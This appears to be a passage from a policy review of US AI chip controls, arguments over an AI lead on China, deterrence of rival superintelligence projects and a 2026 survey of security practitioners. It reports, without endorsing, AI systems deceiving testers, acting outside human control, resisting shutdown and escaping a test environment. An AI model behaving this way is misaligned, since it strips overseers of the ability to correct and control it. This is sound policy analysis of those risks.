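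Chhabra and Buchanan both spoke after ChatGPT had made an early interest in AI look farsighted, and the Carnegie Endowment thanks Chhabra, McGuire and Sullivan for helping with the history it published. Buchanan's 2020 article is better evidence because he wrote it before the decision to impose the 2022 controls. He already thought then that compute was decisive, but in a competition between states. Neither he nor Chhabra presented the controls as a way to gain time for safety work.

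### The October 2024 memorandum

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that gave orders to the defense and intelligence agencies, among others. Buchanan, who worked on it, told CSIS that it was meant to keep American AI accelerating in a safe and responsible way.

Most of what he described was about speed. He said that AI was the first revolutionary technology the Pentagon had not paid for, so the government understood it less well than it had understood nuclear weapons or satellites. The Pentagon had used narrow AI programs for years and now had to bring in large, general-purpose models from private companies. The memorandum also required Buchanan's office to study what was stopping companies from building enough power supply for their data centers.

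The administration relied for testing on the AI Safety Institute, an office without regulatory power in the Commerce Department's standards agency. Under the memorandum, the institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the institute examine their models. Buchanan said staff at AI companies welcomed the help because they knew little about subjects such as biology, in which the government had long experience.

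The memorandum dealt with loss of control in its list of things to test. Besides checking whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, the institute was to check whether it could carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the development of other models that could. But the institute had no power to delay a release, whatever it found. Buchanan said the government had "very little control over what companies put out".

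A speaker earlier that day had complained that the memorandum and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI seemed to come from different administrations. Buchanan answered that people saw a conflict only because they disagreed about whether safety slows development. "You can go faster when you go safer," he said, and gave the example of railroads, where safety standards reduced accidents and let trains run faster.

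If Buchanan is right about AI, safety work makes up for the time it takes, so nobody needs a lead to make time for it. A lead is useful for work that does slow development, such as finding out why a model deceives its testers before training a stronger one. Railroads could learn from crashes because the damage was local and people survived to investigate. Someone worried about an AI system that people cannot switch off has to do the safety work before that system exists, and may have to pause development while doing it.

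### The argument at Anthropic

In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that well-enforced chip controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of that time to learn how AI models work internally before building the most powerful ones. Examining a model's internal calculations might reveal a wrong aim that tests of its behavior miss.

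Chhabra, who ran Anthropic's national security policy, put more weight on China. He told Schneider that there were three races: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to use them in government and business. China had the engineers, electricity and money to build frontier models, he said, so chips were America's main advantage for the next several years. He expected transformative AI within three years. He thought that even people who put the chance at only 60 or 70 percent should prepare for it, and that the United States "shouldn't try to make this a close race".

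Chhabra also described safety work that Anthropic had done with the government's nuclear weapons agency on classifiers, programs that can detect when someone is trying to get dangerous nuclear information from a model. This work guards against misuse, and a company can do it while building more powerful models. He did not say when Anthropic would stop building them. He praised the Trump administration's drive to adopt AI, a few months before the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

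Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls. It competes with Chinese companies, and American AI companies "can't get enough" chips, according to CNAS (2026). An American company may be able to buy the chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China. Nvidia has the opposite interest and lobbied hard against the controls. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, as he told ChinaTalk. This is a reason to ask Anthropic for a more definite promise about what it would do with a lead, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

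### Spending a six-month lead

Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor when it discovers that its newest model sometimes deceives the people testing it. The company stops building stronger models for the four months it needs to fix the problem, while the Chinese company continues at its usual pace. When the American company starts again, it is still two months ahead.

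If the lead is only three months, the Chinese company catches up before the repair is finished and ends up a month ahead. The American managers may not know how long their lead is, because their competitor could have a better model that it has not released. If they know only that the lead is between three and six months, they can safely spend less than three months on the repair, which is not enough time to finish it.

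Now suppose the lead over China is six months, but a second American company is only one month behind the first and refuses to pause. After a month, the second company has caught up, and its model may have the same fault. The first company has lost customers without making anyone safer. The United States is still six months ahead of China, but it can use those months for safety only if the leading companies agree to stop together or the government makes them.

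After the four-month repair, the company has two months of its lead left for the next problem, unless chip controls or better research have widened the gap again. Sometimes it can delay only a release and continue its research, in which case it may lose sales but keep most of its technical lead.

Estimates from late 2026 put the actual gap near the figures in this example. Raschka estimated that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put downloadable models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's top models behind by "several months or more" and attributes the gap partly to a shortage of compute. All of these estimates are well short of Amodei's one or two years.

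The estimates compare only the test results of released models. They do not measure how many copies of a model each country can run. A chip shortage probably matters most there, because serving millions of users takes far more chips than answering a set of test questions.

The measured gaps between American and Chinese models also don't show how quickly China could progress without American work to learn from. A three-month gap means that American models reached the same score three months earlier. If Chinese developers save time by learning from American models and research, an American pause would slow them too, so a three-month lead would last longer than three months, but it would not if they depend little on American work.

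### Whether controls help China's chip industry

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology. The Carnegie Endowment found that their department expected China to catch up anyway and thought that American chips inside Chinese systems would give Washington leverage in future negotiations over AI. Without those chips, China might become just as capable and less dependent. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who enforced the controls, said in December 2024 that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand".

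Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes recent innovations to better memory management and synthetic data rather than to the most advanced chips. It also points to Huawei's Mate60 Pro, a phone released in 2023 despite controls on 5G technology. In a law review article, Cremean (2026) concludes that export controls on AI have marginal benefits at best and may be counterproductive.

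Some people who care about AI safety share chip sellers' worry that export controls will push China to make its own chips. CNAS (2023) published a warning that broad, leaky controls could weaken "a key lever for AI governance". As long as developers everywhere need American chips, Washington can attach conditions to their sale, perhaps including safety tests. It loses that leverage once China makes its own.

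Chhabra answers that China had already decided to make its own chips, at the latest when the first Trump administration acted against the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei. In his view China has done the same in one industry after another, buying a product until Chinese companies can make it and then pushing out the foreign supplier. He thinks the right question is where China would be today with American chips as well as its own engineers and electricity.

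AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* estimates that without controls SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would probably have become a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung or Intel, and second only to TSMC. That estimate can't be tested directly, but after almost three years of controls, China had not replaced the chips it could no longer buy. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed.

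Flynn warned in 2020 that chip controls would backfire if China could still buy chipmaking equipment, which helps to explain the mixed results. The 2022 rule covered both chips and equipment, but the Dutch and Japanese restrictions came later and were looser. Schneider told Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls began. Chinese companies had a new reason to make chips and could still buy many of the machines they needed. Buchanan agreed that the United States could have been more aggressive by using the foreign direct product rule to ban nearly all such equipment, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese.

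Gupta and Reddie doubt that compute is the right thing to restrict. Ukrainian forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 chip. Chinese-origin data exist for training a program to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with the controls.

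The Ukrainian models and the ship data are strong evidence against the official case that chip controls will hold back China's military. They matter less to someone worried about losing control of AI, because a small program that recognizes radar dishes will not escape human control. DeepSeek's R1 is better evidence against the plan to buy time, because it is a general-purpose model and shows that skilled engineers can partly make up for worse chips. According to Chhabra, Amodei concluded instead that if Chinese engineers are that good, it is even more important to keep better chips from them.

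### Whether controls invite a race

The Wire China reported that one observer called the controls "an act of war" when they appeared. In the cycle of retaliation that followed, China limited American access to critical minerals and rare earths. The two governments had discussed a private channel between Sullivan and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, at the end of 2022, but disputes, including the one over the controls, delayed it.

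The security dilemma applies here too. Even if American officials want a lead only so that they can be careful, China sees a rival cutting off technology it needs for its hospitals and factories as well as its missiles, and announcing that it wants the largest lead it can get. Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow, but his instruction on competition with China more generally was "Go for the jugular". A Chinese official who knew only the policy could not tell whether the United States wanted its lead for safety or for dominance, and would have good reason to speed up in either case.

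Chhabra disputes that Washington started the race. He told the Carnegie Endowment that the United States was at last "pushing back in the tech war" that China had waged for decades. The controls also did not rule out cooperation. Sullivan and Wang met in Vienna in May 2023, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement did not require either country to slow its AI development, so it is weak evidence that China would accept limits on frontier models while the United States blocked its access to the chips needed to build them.

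### Who would slow down

Buchanan said in late 2025 that the best argument for a compute lead is that "it buys us time", and that a country that does not use the time gets "zero points". By using the time, he meant adopting AI. He feared that America would invent AI and other countries would exploit it, just as Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War but Germany worked out how to use it in the Second. He wanted the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to put new models to work soon after their release.

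Many supporters of the controls can accept this and still argue that a lead makes caution possible without guaranteeing it, and that a country that has fallen behind will be under even more pressure to skip tests. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that a lead is better than no lead, not that it justifies the controls' drawbacks. If the United States uses its lead only to adopt AI faster, the case for the controls has to rest on military and economic advantage, as Sullivan's did.

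Amodei's plan requires someone with the authority to decide that a system is too dangerous to develop further and to make every leading American company comply. The 2024 memorandum gave no one that authority. Without it, a company thinking of stopping has to consider its lead over other American companies, which is probably shorter than its lead over China and can't be lengthened by export controls.

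## The view that superintelligence is a strategic weapon

In Amodei's plan, a lead in AI gives a country a year or two for safety work. Since 2024, other writers have argued that a lead in superintelligence could become permanent. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. These writers borrowed heavily from nuclear history but disagreed about its lesson. Some wanted the United States to build superintelligence first, as it had built the atomic bomb. Others thought any country that tried should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

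### Decisive strategic advantage

A country has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that rivals can no longer resist it. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that such a country is almost certain to get what it wants from any adversary, though it might suffer heavy losses. For example, it could win a war against a nuclear power and still lose a city to a surviving missile.

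A small lead could grow this large if AI systems took over AI research. Suppose one country is three months ahead of another when its systems begin doing a year's worth of research every month. By the time the second country reaches the same point, the leader has done another three years' worth, and its systems are far more capable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs.

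A government that believes this has a strong reason to race. It may lose its independence for good if it holds back and its rival does not, and nobody can threaten it again if it wins.

The belief that superintelligence is a strategic weapon can also make an attack look sensible. Suppose a government thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being permanently subjugated if its rival's project continues. It also thinks a cyberattack would stop the project, but with a one-in-twenty chance of starting a catastrophic war. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, attacking looks safer than waiting. But if the chance of subjugation is really one in a hundred, attacking is more dangerous, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which figure is right.

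Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any lead would be decisive. Delaney points out that a country can physically disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every missile would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven. He doubts that any single moment would give one country control over the others, because scientists still have to test discoveries and factories still have to make things. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else is more dangerous than any particular weapon.

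Researchers disagree about whether nuclear history can settle such questions. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz thinks the comparison can still provide useful concepts and warnings, including about nuclear policies that would not work for AI.

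### Building it first

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to Aalborg University. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay predicting that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage". He wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, Lawfare reported.

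Aschenbrenner (2024) thought no startup could handle superintelligence and expected the government to run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, he wanted AI companies to protect their work from foreign spies. He wrote that they were handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter".

He treated loss of control as a separate threat. He wrote that reliably controlling AI much smarter than people was an unsolved technical problem. He thought researchers could solve it, but that things could easily go wrong if AI improved very quickly, and that failure could be catastrophic. He wrote in one heading that a healthy lead "will be decisive for safety", so for him racing and caution went together. Like Amodei's plan, his works only if the leader uses its lead for caution.

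The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a discouraging precedent for keeping such a lead. Hatz describes a study in which the philosopher Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got through the project's security. Ord concluded that even with protection as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. With rivals that close, a country that postponed its safety research until just before it built powerful AI would have very little time for that research.

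Aschenbrenner had no career in defense or intelligence, and he had a financial interest in his forecast. He founded an investment fund based on it, and Aalborg University says the fund came to manage more than $1.5 billion.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body, went further on November 19, 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations to Congress was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commissioners defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, and they wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority.

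The commissioners offered little evidence about AGI itself. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their report as calling the United States and China "neck and neck", but that description covers critical and emerging technologies in general, and the leader varies by technology. It does not show that China had a crash program for AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. His argument supports putting AI to use quickly more than it supports inventing AGI first.

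The recommendation does not mention misalignment. When Axios (2025) interviewed vice chair Randall Schriver and commissioner Michael Kuiken about it in February 2025, neither Congress nor the Trump administration was planning much regulation of AI companies. A government project that followed the recommendation would have depended on its own managers to notice that a system was dangerous and stop work on it.

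### Threatening to disable it

A month later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rejected the Manhattan Project plan because it assumed that rivals would do nothing. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. Two months before the paper, Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project had asked for AGI "moonshots" and for plans to disrupt hostile AGI systems. He and his co-authors warned that other countries would make plans to disrupt American AGI systems too.

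"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival that built superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of it, and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would have little reason to start. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

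The attacks would form an escalation ladder. A state might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The first steps would give the other side a chance to back down. The plan would place data centers far from cities to reduce the risk to civilians. It also calls for keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and making the American economy and armed forces more competitive.

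Hendrycks and colleagues present loss of control both as a threat in itself and as a reason to deter other states. A government that fears only Chinese domination can protect itself by winning the race, but winning will not help if nobody can control what the winner builds. The risk of losing control would also give America's allies a reason to object to an American project, even if they trusted American intentions.

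### Seeing a rival's project

Deterrence of this kind requires each government to know roughly how far the other has got. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains why that is difficult. Satellites can find data centers and analysts can count chips, but a better algorithm leaves little physical evidence. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed much less computing power to develop it than they expected.

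Arnold describes two mistakes American officials might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new design for AI models and do nothing until it was too late. China would also have many places to watch, because at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research.

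Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt their plan. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make mistakes less likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, but under the plan it would gain the ability to detect them only by making the threat. MIRI suggests that a state could threaten other targets to get inspections, but calls this unprecedented and a form of blackmail.

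The outlet that published Arnold's criticism has Hendrycks as its editor-in-chief and the Center for AI Safety as its funder.

### Stopping it

Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to weak security at the laboratories and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. These are good reasons to think sabotage would slow a project down, but stopping one is much harder.

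Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI also cites the Stuxnet attack on Iran, which probably affected only 11 percent of the uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress, only more slowly. Such exercises show what players think would happen, so they are weak evidence about a real attack.

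Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This would be even harder if developers moved into fortified sites or split training among many places. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence could then come to depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that building such defenses would take time and money away from AI research. It would also reveal that a state was determined to proceed, giving its rivals a reason to take stronger measures. Under their plan, states would therefore leave their most important AI projects somewhat exposed. A government would have to be very confident in the arrangement to agree, since the same weaknesses would let a foreign power steal its models.

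### Choosing when to strike

A government that wants to deter something has to make clear what it will not accept. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the main red line. They say disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is designing the next generation by itself.

A laboratory might approach that point gradually, with its AI doing half of the research this year, 60 percent six months later, and then 70 and 80 percent. No single step would seem to justify a war, but together they take the laboratory to full automation. MIRI adds that a model built to write ordinary software may also be good at AI research, and that developers can improve it considerably after its main training. Waiting until a recursion has begun leaves very little time to react.

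It is uncertain how much time states would have to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also say that red lines need not be exact to deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out. Delaney gives the example of Russian drones and aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a member state to shoot one down, but the possibility still restrains it.

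In both examples, however, the other side knows what kind of act would be dangerous. A company that trains a better model may not see itself as doing anything hostile. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in data centers. Inspectors could check that limit more easily, but it would also delay some useful AI.

### Believing the threat

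RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr pointed out a weakness in the threat. A state ends up without superintelligence whether it gives up its project or its rivals destroy it. Unless the attack does further damage, a state that continues its project until it is attacked loses little more than the money it spent, and it has a chance of succeeding first. MIRI makes a similar argument in terms of deterrence theory. A state that cannot ensure a rival's project will fail has to threaten punishment beyond the project, which increases the risk of war.

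A state that thinks it is close to building superintelligence also has a reason to hurry, because superintelligence might protect it from the attack. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that the two sides would watch each other with near paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say the plan can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state may choose safer methods if its rivals reserve their harshest threats for the riskiest ones. They also reject RAND's description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive". They say those words fit the attempt to dominate everyone else, and that sabotaging such an attempt is self-defense. That argument assumes the saboteur is right about what its rival is building.

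Under mutual assured destruction, both sides could retaliate after any first strike, so neither had much to gain from attacking. Mazarr says MAIM reverses this because it relies on a readiness to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare their plan to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.

Delaney tried to put numbers on the argument, with China as the attacker:

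| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70 percent |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60 percent |
| If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60 percent |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that deterrence works. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and the premises affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Still, the estimates show how someone could think sabotage plausible without expecting it to keep the peace.

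Delaney explains that whether such a standoff would be desirable depends partly on how hard alignment is. If researchers are unlikely to make superintelligence safe without a long pause, a forced slowdown may be worth some risk of war. If they can make it safe without a long pause, or if a nuclear war would be bad enough, avoiding escalation matters more.

### RAND's five problems

RAND had begun to treat AGI as a subject for security planning before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a list of five problems in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee the next month:

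- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to respond in kind.
- It might gradually change the balance of power by favoring countries that are good at adopting it.
- It might help people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act independently, outside human control.
- The race to build it might cause a war, even if governments were wrong about what it could do.

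The fourth problem includes misalignment. Mitre told the senators that an AGI could act against its designers' intentions and, in the extreme case, resist being shut down. He gave this problem the same weight as the others and did not use it to argue for threatening foreign projects. On the second problem, he leaned toward adoption, saying that military history suggests using a new technology well matters more than achieving the breakthrough first.

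Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argued that officials should prepare for AI crises whatever they thought of the technology's prospects. They compared such crises to the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which overturned presidents' plans. RAND has also run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players act as a National Security Council committee of senior officials and recommend a response. RAND and Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned papers on how an AGI race might lead to instability (*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025).

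Several RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives to both racing and sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improves its intelligence on the other and keeps up in AI. He also wants the United States to disperse and protect its data centers, strengthen its networks, and prepare for AI-assisted terrorism and for systems that escape control. He treats loss of control as one of many separate dangers that will build up over time, and his remedies include broad work on alignment. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the AI industry more resilient to discourage conflict.

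RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy and does not treat AGI as the finish line. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) counts the harm from accidents and misuse against each country's gains, so a country that manages those risks well can come out ahead of one with better models.

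RAND's researchers would protect the data centers that Hendrycks wants to leave vulnerable. Which approach is wiser depends mostly on how superintelligence arrives. If it comes in many small steps, a country with strong defenses can wait and adapt. But if AI systems that improve themselves can produce it within months, strong defenses may protect the project that everyone else most needs to stop.

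Nuclear history offers some support for Hendrycks's hope that vulnerability would lead to agreements. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international body. According to a RAND study that Hatz describes, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. This history also gives reason to doubt that rivals would accept an AI agreement that made one country's lead permanent.

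### The Pentagon's steering committee

Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre, introduced a bill in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025)). Congress included a version in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law that December, and renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that RAND's testimony led to the bill.

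The law required the defense secretary to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, and it must meet at least every three months. Its first duty is to write a policy for AI more advanced than anything that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to such AI, from frontier models to computer chips modeled on the brain.

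AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a page in a database of AI laws, lists six duties for the committee. Two concern what adversaries might do with AI, including any pursuit of AGI. A third, developing a strategy for adopting advanced AI, covers human control. The committee must propose safeguards to keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and assess whether people will be able to override the systems. The text does not name misalignment or direct the committee to study whether a system might try to defeat an override.

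Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold reviewed the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions and found that many were meant to speed up adoption, while others required standards, including a common method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's legal authority ends that December.

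## What national security practitioners say when asked

In a September 2026 survey of people in national security, most respondents saw a real chance of losing control of AI, though more of them ranked misuse among the top threats. The survey is the best evidence about a wider group than the writers behind the four main views, because people who publish about AI are a small and unusual part of the profession. People in national security are often said to care about China and leave loss of control to AI researchers, and at two congressional hearings, in 2023 and 2025, witnesses and politicians did talk much more about China.

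### Who answered the survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank, sent 350 invitations to a survey, and 111 people completed it between April 30 and July 15, 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 percent of them worked or had worked for the US government. Their median time in government was ten years, and nearly a quarter had served for at least twenty. Of those with government experience, 47 percent had worked at the Defense Department, 36 percent at the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President. Respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries.

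Respondents answered in confidence, and IST offered each $150. The survey had more than 70 questions, some only for specialists in cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, or chemical and biological weapons. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, wrote the foreword with IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner.

### The threats they ranked highest

Each respondent ranked three threats from AI to US national security. Seventy-two percent included adversarial misuse, such as biological or cyber weapons made with AI. Automated disinformation came second, at 51 percent. Two threats tied for third at 39 percent: security flaws in AI systems, and humans gradually ceding agency to AI.

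These categories do not fit the usual argument about China and loss of control very well. An adversary could be the Chinese army or a terrorist with a laboratory, so the 72 percent figure does not measure worry about China specifically. Ceding agency means handing over one decision after another until people can no longer take them back, which can happen even if every system works as its makers intended. One respondent worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI".

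A question about the military use of AI separates the two dangers better. Sixty-two percent of respondents put AI that speeds up operations beyond human command among their top three concerns, and it ranked highest on average. Weapons that kill without human authorization came second, and adversaries' AI eroding American technological superiority came third. Respondents therefore ranked the problem of speed that Scharre described in 2018 above the erosion of superiority that led Work to start the Third Offset.

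Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 percent expected it to reduce the risk, and 27 percent were uncertain. Someone can fear a war with China without thinking that the United States should move faster. Some respondents wanted to win the competition, while others wanted to shift resources toward arms control even if that made American systems less capable.

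### The chance of losing control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters toward both ends, so the median does not represent a shared view.

It is also unclear what each respondent understood by AI operating outside human control, which covers both an agent that escapes a test environment for an afternoon and a superintelligence that nobody can ever switch off. Many probably had something short of a disaster in mind, since only 26 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within fifty years below 1 percent.

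Most respondents thought they had little time to prepare for AGI, which the survey defined as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Their median date for AGI was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty people said AI would never reach that level. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and the same share were skeptical.

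Forty-two people, mostly cybersecurity specialists, also answered a question about an AI system that exceeds its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident that the operators could regain control, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 48 percent said it "depends entirely on implementation". This result is more useful than the 33 percent figure because the question described a specific situation that specialists know something about, but the group was small.

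People may give a high number when asked about loss of control and still not think about it much. The survey offers a partial check, because respondents could also write in their own words what the security community most misunderstood about AI. The most common answer was that the community underestimated the pace of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe those who raised misalignment and loss of control as "a smaller but insistent group", although a summary elsewhere in their report attributes the same concern to most respondents. The first description is probably more reliable, since it is fuller and comes with the quotations.

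### Risk above the acceptable level

IST modeled the project partly on a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to continue. IST asked respondents how large a risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent, 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

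The best-known result compares these limits with the same people's estimates of the actual risk. Sixty-one percent put the risk at or above their own limit. But only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions:

| Estimated risk of catastrophe by 2050 | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range than the acceptable limit | 45 percent | 25 |
| In the same range | 16 percent | 9 |
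| In a lower range | 39 percent | 22 |

The first two rows include 34 people, less than a third of the 111 respondents. Shanahan and Reiner nevertheless attribute the result to "a majority of respondents", and IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), attributes it to "a majority of national security experts". Counting the middle row is also generous, because someone whose two answers both fall between 1 and 5 percent may think the risk is 2 percent and the limit is 4 percent.

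The 25 people in the first row still matter because they have spent much of their careers weighing danger against national advantage, and they think the risks of leading in AI outweigh the benefits. Their answer suggests that practitioners don't care only about beating China.

### Speed against safety

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked about the balance between the speed of AI development and safety. The answers were:

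| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritize speed | 2 percent |
| Lean toward speed | 27 percent |
| Balanced | 38 percent |
| Lean toward safety | 20 percent |
| Strongly prioritize safety | 12 percent |

In a group of 111 respondents, 32 percent favored safety and 29 percent favored speed, a difference of three or four people. The paper describes the group as "slightly skewed toward caution" and also as having "no settled position". The second description is more accurate. However, about thirteen people strongly favored safety, while only about two strongly favored speed.

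Respondents gave clearer answers about particular policies. Only 10 percent wanted to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is what the leading companies are trying to build. Ninety-six percent said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56 percent wanted a ban on machines killing without human authorization. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent were opposed.

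They had less faith in diplomacy as protection against catastrophe. Only 44 percent rated international coordination as effective, the lowest figure for any measure. Testing and evaluating models rated highest, at 74 percent in one part of the report and 79 percent in another. But many respondents thought the government could not test systems independently and relied too much on what AI companies told it. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, prominently featured that dependence in its coverage of the survey.

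### How representative the answers are

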